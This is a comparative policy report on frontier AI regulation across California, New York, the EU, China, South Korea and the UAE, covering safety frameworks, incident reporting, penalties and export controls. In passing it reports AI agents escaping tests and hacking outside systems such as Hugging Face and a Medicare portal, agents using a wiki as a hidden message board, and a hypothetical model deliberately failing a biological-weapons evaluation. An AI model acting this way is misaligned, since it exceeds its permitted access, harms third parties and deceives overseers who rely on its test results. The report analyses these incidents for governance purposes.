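OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. The second version, from April 2025, dropped that category, and METR's comparison lists only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for it. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully.

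Anthropic changed a more basic commitment in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Earlier versions of its framework required it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version dropped this unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if one careful company stopped while others continued.

SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework, but if the changes are material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It cannot lawfully depart from the version it has published or make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

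*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have breached SB 53, though only the attorney general can seek penalties.

The same mechanism gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a specific test by a specific date takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. The xAI framework that METR quotes describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and a commitment worded that way would be hard to breach. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world, so how the state treats such wording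 is likely to matter elsewhere.

Companies sometimes push for stricter rules. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the company's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The EU code addresses the objection more directly by setting a minimum. OpenAI signed the whole code, so it must assess harmful manipulation for its covered models in the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. A signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text. It can still accept more risk, but it must justify that decision to the AI Office, which can ask for further justification.

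## Reporting serious incidents

California and the EU require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their models, and New York will do so from January 2027. China and South Korea set shorter deadlines, but their rules cover breaches of computer networks in general. The UAE and the US federal government have no published reporting duty aimed at frontier developers. The definitions of a reportable incident overlap so little that a developer whose model weights were stolen might have to notify officials in the EU, China and South Korea, but not in California or New York.

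| Regime | What triggers a report | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymous totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Yearly anonymous totals, from 2028 |
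| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | No duty to publish |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious incident, including weight theft | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As under the Act | No duty to publish |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network incident above a set severity | Discovery | 4 hours for most companies | Provincial internet regulator | No duty to publish |
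| South Korea, network law | Intrusion into computer systems | Awareness | 24 hours | Science ministry or its internet security agency | No duty to publish |
| UAE, G42 policy | Incident under company policy | Not specified | None | G42's own staff; government bodies in some cases | No duty to publish |

### California and New York

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

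- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

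California makes developers report the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. This condition excludes most of the incidents a regulator would want to hear about early. The Forbes article reposted by the GCSP lists both events as reportable but omits the condition.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If a terrorist group stole a model's weights and was planning an attack with them, the theft would not meet that definition until somebody was hurt, so SB 53 would not require the developer to report it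 before then.

The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Each year the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law covers so few developers, the office may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

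New York's amended act uses the same definition, but its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The reasonable-belief trigger stops a company from gaining time by delaying its formal conclusion.

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley treats New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. CSIS contrasts New York's single deadline with the graded systems in California and the EU, but the amended act also includes California's 24-hour rule.

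### The EU's graded deadlines

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

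The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns this into deadlines for its signatories:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

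The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report if it is reasonably likely to be correct. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

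The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that the theft of weights is not a serious incident until it leads to one of the listed harms. The Commission would probably disagree. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, based on the information specified in the code.

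High-risk uses of AI, such as hiring tools, have a separate reporting article, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on it does not cover general-purpose models. One death involving a medical tool built on a frontier model could therefore lead to two reports, one from the toolmaker and one from the model's developer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm is not sure this will hold in practice.

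### What counts as an incident in China

China's shortest deadlines come from the Cyberspace Administration's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules apply to anyone who runs a network or provides online services in mainland China. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, and has negative effects on the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error or a software fault.

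A report is required only for incidents in the upper grades of severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information or a direct economic loss above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Most companies must tell the regulator's provincial office within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report.

The rules cover a model's misbehaviour only when it causes harm. If an AI agent deleted a company's main database, the company might well have to report it, because software faults count. It would not have to report a model that lied to its testers, or tried and failed to copy itself elsewhere, because no network would have been harmed. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, providers must also report illegal content they discover. A Chinese company could therefore have to report a chatbot's answer about politics, even though it would have no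 duty to report that the chatbot had hidden a dangerous ability.

China's binding deadlines for reporting serious incidents are in its cybersecurity rules, which were not written with frontier models in mind. The Forbes article attributes rapid reporting to "China's frameworks", but the TC260 framework is guidance and cannot require it.

### South Korea and G42

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires covered developers to have a system for responding to safety incidents but sets no deadline for reporting one. The country's general network law fills part of this gap by requiring online service providers to report a hack to the Ministry of Science and ICT or the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) within 24 hours of learning of it. The network law also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users.

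G42's framework provides for an incident response plan and calls for sharing non-sensitive information about incidents with relevant government bodies. It sets no deadline and names no body, so G42 decides what is sensitive and whom to tell. The Forbes article counts this as "transparency and escalation", which is fair as a description of company policy. Other UAE rules, such as those on personal data, might require a report if an incident involved the information they protect.

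### Example: stolen weights

At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, a developer discovers that hackers have copied the weights of its best model. The company operates in all five places and has signed the EU code, and the model is above every compute threshold. The thieves took no personal data and nobody has been hurt. The deadlines below ignore time zones.

| Place | Who must be told | By when | On what condition |
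|---|---|---|---|
| China | Provincial internet regulator | Monday 13:00 | The theft was from a network in China and is severe enough |
| South Korea | Science ministry or KISA | Tuesday 09:00 | The hackers broke into systems behind the Korean service |
| European Union | AI Office; national authorities as applicable | Saturday 16 January | None |
| New York | Nobody yet | None | 72 hours if death or injury results |
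| California | Nobody yet | None | 15 days if death or injury results |
| US federal government | Nobody under a frontier AI rule | None | Other laws may apply |
| United Arab Emirates | Nobody under a frontier AI rule | None | Other laws may apply |

If the developer kept its weights only on American servers, the Chinese duty would probably not apply, and it would be doubtful whether the Korean one did. The EU report might then be the only one that the AI and cybersecurity rules in the table clearly required, even though the burglary happened in the United States. Securities rules adopted in 2023 also require a company listed on an American stock exchange to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

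Suppose the developer learns at 15:00 on Wednesday that someone has used the stolen model to cause an injury. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it to New York by 15:00 on Saturday and to California by 28 January. If more people are in imminent danger, it must tell the police or another suitable authority by 15:00 on Thursday.

The developer would probably tell the FBI and CAISI on the first day, regardless of what the law required, because it would want help. But a reporting duty is meant for companies that would prefer to keep quiet.

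### Example: a model that deceives its testers

Suppose instead that nothing was stolen, but on the same Monday staff discover that the model deliberately failed a test of its knowledge of biological weapons, and that nothing outside the company has been affected.

The four-hour duty in China and the 24-hour duty in South Korea do not apply here, because nobody has broken into a network or damaged one. The EU code's five-day deadline does not apply either. The code counts a model that detects a test and underperforms as deceptive, but it does not make deception by itself a serious incident. Because the test no longer supports the signatory's risk assessment, the signatory would still have to revise the assessment and tell the AI Office. In South Korea, the developer would handle the finding through its ordinary risk management, and the ministry could learn of it that way. The UAE again has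 no rule.

California and New York did not require a report of the theft, but they might require one for the deliberately failed test. The exclusion for tests may not apply, because this test was designed to measure biological knowledge, not to provoke deception. It is unclear, though, whether the failure meets the rest of the definition, which requires that it subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring" and show materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, New York's deadline is 09:00 on Thursday and California's is 26 January.

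The definition also covers only deception "against the frontier developer". If the model had deceived CAISI's testers or an outside evaluator but not the developer's own staff, the clause might not apply.

The two examples produce nearly opposite lists of jurisdictions. On the facts given, no jurisdiction clearly requires an urgent report of both events, although the Forbes article lists both among the incidents that governments could agree to define together.

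### The Australian Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a case of slow incident reporting in Australia from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

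OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reports his "extreme" concern about the breach itself.

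OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine more days to inform the officials who coordinate such cases. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its report.

If the agent had hacked a similar portal in one of the five jurisdictions, OpenAI would probably have owed a prompt report only in the EU. It signed the code, which covers cyberattacks and applies to model versions with few or no safeguards. If OpenAI became aware on 12 August, its deadline was 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The company could have argued that a breach without patient records was not "serious", but taking control of a government server is hard to dismiss. The code doesn't limit incidents to those inside the EU, so OpenAI may have owed the AI Office a report on the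 actual breach in Australia. The code doesn't provide for publishing such reports, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent attacked a third party instead of deceiving its developer. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models either. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards this as a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), so the definition of a reportable incident may change.

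In China and South Korea, the main duty to report would have fallen on the hacked portal's operator, Services Australia, which could not report a breach it had not noticed. No published UAE rule would have required OpenAI to report it.

### A common 72-hour window

The 72-hour window proposed in the Forbes article matches EU aviation rules, but the article's comparison with nuclear power and public health is loose. American nuclear plants must report an emergency within an hour, and countries must notify the World Health Organization of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Europe's data protection law is a closer model, since it gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

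A 72-hour limit would be stricter than California's 15 days and the EU code's five days for stolen weights, but looser than the EU code's two days for critical infrastructure and the Chinese and Korean deadlines. Governments could therefore agree on it only as a maximum, and those with shorter deadlines would keep them.

A company knows very little after three days, which is the usual objection to such a short deadline. But the first report need not contain much, and New York and the EU both let developers add to it later. In the Australian case, a 72-hour rule running from 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email.

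Agreeing on the definition of a serious incident will be much harder than agreeing on a deadline. If California only replaced 15 days with 72 hours, its developers would still not have to report the Medicare breach or a theft of weights in which nobody was hurt. The Forbes article suggests a common list: theft of weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Most of these would improve on the American state laws, but behaviour outside intended limits would need a severity test because it would cover almost any software bug.

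A deadline also does not make a company look for incidents. If the deadline is counted from discovery, a developer that rarely checks its logs will have fewer reports to file than a careful one. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to monitor their models and to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. A common standard without some duty to monitor would penalise the companies that search most thoroughly for incidents.

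### Near misses and deception in the FRONTIER Act

The November revision of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, addresses near misses and deception. The state laws do not address near misses and cover deception only narrowly.

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories have to report near misses only when they form part of a pattern connected to an incident that did happen. Yet if catastrophes are rare, near misses will provide most of the evidence about how one might occur. American aviation has long encouraged such reports. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and others in the field, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

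AI developers would have far more events to sort through than pilots do. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and almost any blocked request for help with a weapon "could have" led to something worse. A workable rule would probably require quick reports only when luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented serious harm, and periodic totals for the rest. Companies would also have a reason to classify near misses as routine unless they had some protection like the one pilots get.

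The states had good reason to exclude tests designed to provoke deception, since developers might run fewer of them if every successful test required a report. But if a model deceives testers during some other evaluation, the company's published safety results may be wrong. A federal rule could require a report whenever deception undermines a result that the developer relied on for release, no matter whom the model deceived. The rule would probably have to be at least as broad as California's, since the bill would displace the state laws.

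### Obstacles to sharing reports across borders

Confidentiality is the first difficulty for the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed incident exchange. California's list of bodies that may receive a report does not include foreign governments, though the federal government could presumably pass a report on to them. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might or might not include foreign ones. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if the two sides have an arrangement to protect it.

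Security is a harder problem because a useful report explains how a thief got in or how a model got around its safeguards, which would also help the next attacker. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese state hackers benefit. An American company would not want to describe an unrepaired flaw through a channel that the Chinese government can read, and Chinese companies have similar reasons to distrust the American government. If a model's weights are stolen, one of the governments exchanging reports may be the main suspect.

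Agreement on reporting forms is more likely. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes an effort to align the EU's rules for high-risk systems with that framework. The United States and South Korea are OECD members. China and the UAE are not, but they could use the same fields for the date, the model version, the type of failure and the safeguards in place.

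To avoid duplicate reports, California and New York can each accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, although New York still requires a copy of the report. Neither state can accept a foreign rule this way. Accepting EU reports would save developers work, but the states would first have to decide whether the theft of a model counts as an incident even if no one has been hurt.

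A more limited exchange could start with incidents that companies have already fixed, leaving out names and technical details. This would not have helped Services Australia, which needed to know about a flaw in its server while it was still unfixed. None of the incident rules compared here requires a developer to warn the organisation its model has attacked.

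## Supervision, penalties and the power to stop a model

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take its model off the EU market. California and New York can seek fixed sums of $1 million to $3 million per violation, and South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000. China's regulators rely mainly on their power to refuse or suspend a service, and the UAE has no published penalty for releasing an unsafe frontier model. As of early December 2026, none of these authorities is publicly known to have fined a developer for breaching a frontier-safety duty.

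| Place | Supervisor | Power to demand information | Maximum fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Commission, through the AI Office | Documents, answers and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California | Attorney general | Subpoenas under general state law | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 |
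| New York, from 2027 | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services | Subpoenas under general state law; required filings | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Large developers may not operate without a current disclosure statement |
| US federal government | None for frontier duties | None for frontier duties | None for frontier duties | Only under other laws, such as export controls |
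| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Documents and inspections | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Can order a developer to stop or correct a violation |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Inspections, including of training data and algorithms | Set by other laws | Can refuse a filing or suspend a service |
| United Arab Emirates | None for frontier duties | None for frontier duties | None for frontier duties | None for frontier duties |

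### The AI Office's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and it must assign the work to its AI Office, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains. Delays in the member states therefore don't hold up enforcement against frontier models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

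The mildest power is to request information. The Commission can ask providers for the documents they must keep under the Act and for anything else it needs to judge compliance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. It can also evaluate the model itself.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure the Commission can then require: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can demand risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The article sets no such precondition for withdrawal, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. In practice, neither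 measure works once a model's weights have been published.

Under Article 93 these measures are requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In each case, the Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider can often avoid an order by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

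A draft procedure from October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). A developer could therefore be fined long after retiring the model.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies received them. A Commission spokesman said at the time that they had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. The requests included questions about copyright, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

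The Commission's tone hardened in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

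By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the companies gave access voluntarily or the Commission used its powers under the Act.

In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

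In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months of enforcement, the AI Office has asked many questions but has not publicly ordered a change to a model or fined anyone.

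Some people want the EU to move faster. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. In November three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check the compute and test results that companies report, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own statements.

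### The exemption for research and testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could plausibly argue that the AI Act does not cover their incidents, which happened during tests, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

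The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory. Applying it to a model that was supposed to stay inside one would stretch its meaning. The Commission may have a better case for treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources suggested it could. If a company also sells the same model or a closely related one in Europe, the Commission can ask whether the company's safety documents took proper account of the escape.

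If the companies win this argument, the EU's strongest powers will not cover many accidents that happen before release. That would be a large gap, because developers run their least restricted models internally.

### The attorneys general of California and New York

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report an incident, or follow its own safety framework, or if it makes a false or misleading statement covered by the law. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face this penalty for failing to do so.

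The law has no rule for counting violations. If a company skips a promised test on five models, the attorney general might allege five violations, while the company would probably argue that it committed only one. The difference could be $4 million in penalties, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's original act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

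Neither state created a power to order a dangerous model off the market. Under California's unfair competition law, the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. This might serve as a substitute, but it would at most make a developer follow SB 53's rules on documents and reports. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, and concludes that the idea lost support.

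There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI is the best-known allegation so far, but a watchdog's complaint does not oblige the attorney general to sue.

### South Korea's ministry

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can demand documents and inspect a company's premises when it suspects a breach of the AI Basic Act's safety duties. If it finds one, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. An order to stop might require the company to suspend a model until it has assessed the risks, but the act does not mention withdrawing or recalling models.

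In South Korea, the ministry can fine a developer that neglects its safety duties only after the developer has disobeyed a ministry order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, a small sum for a frontier AI company.

The grace period for fines lasts until at least 22 January 2027. During this period, the ministry plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. It does not appear to have issued an order or a fine over the safety of a frontier model.

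### China's regulators

China's regulators can stop a launch by not accepting the provider's filing. After launch, they can inspect the service and ask where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. They can order corrections and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also have Chinese networks block access to services based abroad.

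China's generative AI measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. The personal data law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. Regulators came close to that limit in 2022, when they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaches of data and security law.

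Chinese regulators use these powers often. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. But the campaign targeted problems such as unregistered services, fake content and tools for cloning faces and voices. No published case shows a Chinese regulator punishing a developer for failing to test for hacking or biological risk. The binding rules don't require such tests, so it is unclear what a regulator could charge the developer with.

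### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has no supervisor for frontier models because it imposes no duties specific to them. The telecommunications regulator can require internet providers to block websites with prohibited content. It could presumably use that power against an AI service, although the power was designed to control content.

The state has another kind of control over G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the company, and Mubadala, a state investment fund, owns part of it. The government could probably stop a G42 model informally. This may be faster than any EU procedure, but it leaves no public decision to challenge or enforce, and a foreign developer has no way to know what would prompt the government to act.

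### What the maximum fines mean for a large developer

The EU can fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. The figures below use approximate exchange rates and are for a single violation.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
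| China, Cybersecurity Law | $1.4 million | 0.007% | 37 minutes |
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea | $20,000 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the EU's figure. The EU's fixed sum of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds that sum.

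Maximum fines overstate the gap, however, because the Commission rarely comes near them. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, it can fine companies up to 10% of turnover. Its first two fines under that law, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Each was about 0.14% of the company's annual revenue, or 1.4% of the maximum. At the same proportion, a $600 million maximum would mean a fine of about $8 million, much closer to what California could collect for several violations. The Trump administration has also threatened trade measures over European fines on American technology companies, giving the Commission another reason for restraint.

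### Proposals for federal orders in the United States

The US federal government has no penalties for frontier-safety failures. But it is the only one of the five governments known to have forced frontier models off the market because of their capabilities, which it did in June through export controls on Anthropic. Proposals in Congress would create powers specifically to stop models.

The revised FRONTIER Act provides for corrective orders, which require a developer to fix a problem, for instance by completing an assessment or adding a safeguard. These orders resemble the first two kinds of measure in the EU's Article 93. They would also fill the main gap in the state laws, under which an attorney general can penalise a developer for a broken promise but has no express power to order the repair of a weak safeguard. The emergency orders in the July text come closer to the EU's power of withdrawal.

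The outline of the SAFE AI Act also proposes an emergency authority. Much depends on details that only a bill will settle, namely how certain the danger must be, how long an order lasts and how soon the developer can go to court. Aviation law offers one model. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate at once, and the airline can appeal to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has 60 days to decide. A similar clause for AI would let the government act within hours and give the developer a right of appeal that doesn't depend on officials' goodwill.

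A third approach relies on daily fines. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million. That is less than a sixth of the EU's maximum for the developer in the example, but the fine would grow as long as the violation continued. It is unclear whether California's penalty would do the same.

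### Whether unequal enforcement defeats the claim of convergence

Critics of the convergence claim can argue that duties are not similar if the maximum fine for breaking them is $600 million in the EU and $20,000 in South Korea. A company that cares only about money would give even a one-in-600 chance of the EU's maximum fine as much weight as a certain $1 million fine in California. It might run a $5 million safety test to comply with EU law but skip it if only Korean law required it. On this view, Korean and European law impose similar duties, but nearly all the incentive to comply comes from the EU's penalties.

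The reply is that fines are a small part of what makes companies comply. Suppose the same developer earns a quarter of its revenue, $5 billion a year, in the EU. Three months off the EU market would cost it $1.25 billion, about twice the maximum fine, and it would lose more if some customers never returned. Governments are also large customers and can make safety evidence a condition of a contract. And a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has reason to fear a public finding that it hid an incident, even if the fine is small.

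The reply is most convincing on market access, but only where a government has the power to close its market and is willing to use it. The EU and China clearly have that power. It is uncertain whether South Korea does, and California's and the UAE's rules for frontier models don't provide it.

Procurement is less reliable, because governments buy AI for many reasons besides safety. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic arose from the company's limits on military uses of its models, so in that case a large customer was pushing for fewer restrictions. Reputational pressure works only if outsiders find out what happened, and the incident rules keep most reports confidential.

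The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic give some support to both sides. The companies handed over documents before the Office formally demanded them, which suggests they care about more than fines. But the Office found the documents inadequate and had to use its legal powers to ask for more, whereas an authority without such powers would have had to accept what it was given.

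## Control of model weights, chips and access across borders

The United States and China have each written a rule to control exports of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, but neither rule is in force. The US administration dropped its rule in May 2025. China's is a draft from October 2026, although Chinese companies must already register the exports it lists. The UAE gets advanced American chips under security conditions that Washington sets. These controls can keep dangerous models away from criminals and rival states, but they also make it harder for governments to test one another's models.

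### The registration duty in Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Announcement No. 48, published by the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026), also imposed a temporary duty that began the same day and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The announcement opened the proposed additions to public comment until 15 November.

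Under this duty, a company must register on the ministry's online platform before it exports a listed technology. Exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October count too. Four situations require registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
- a change that gives a foreign party ownership or control of the technology;
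- any other case that the ministry specifies.

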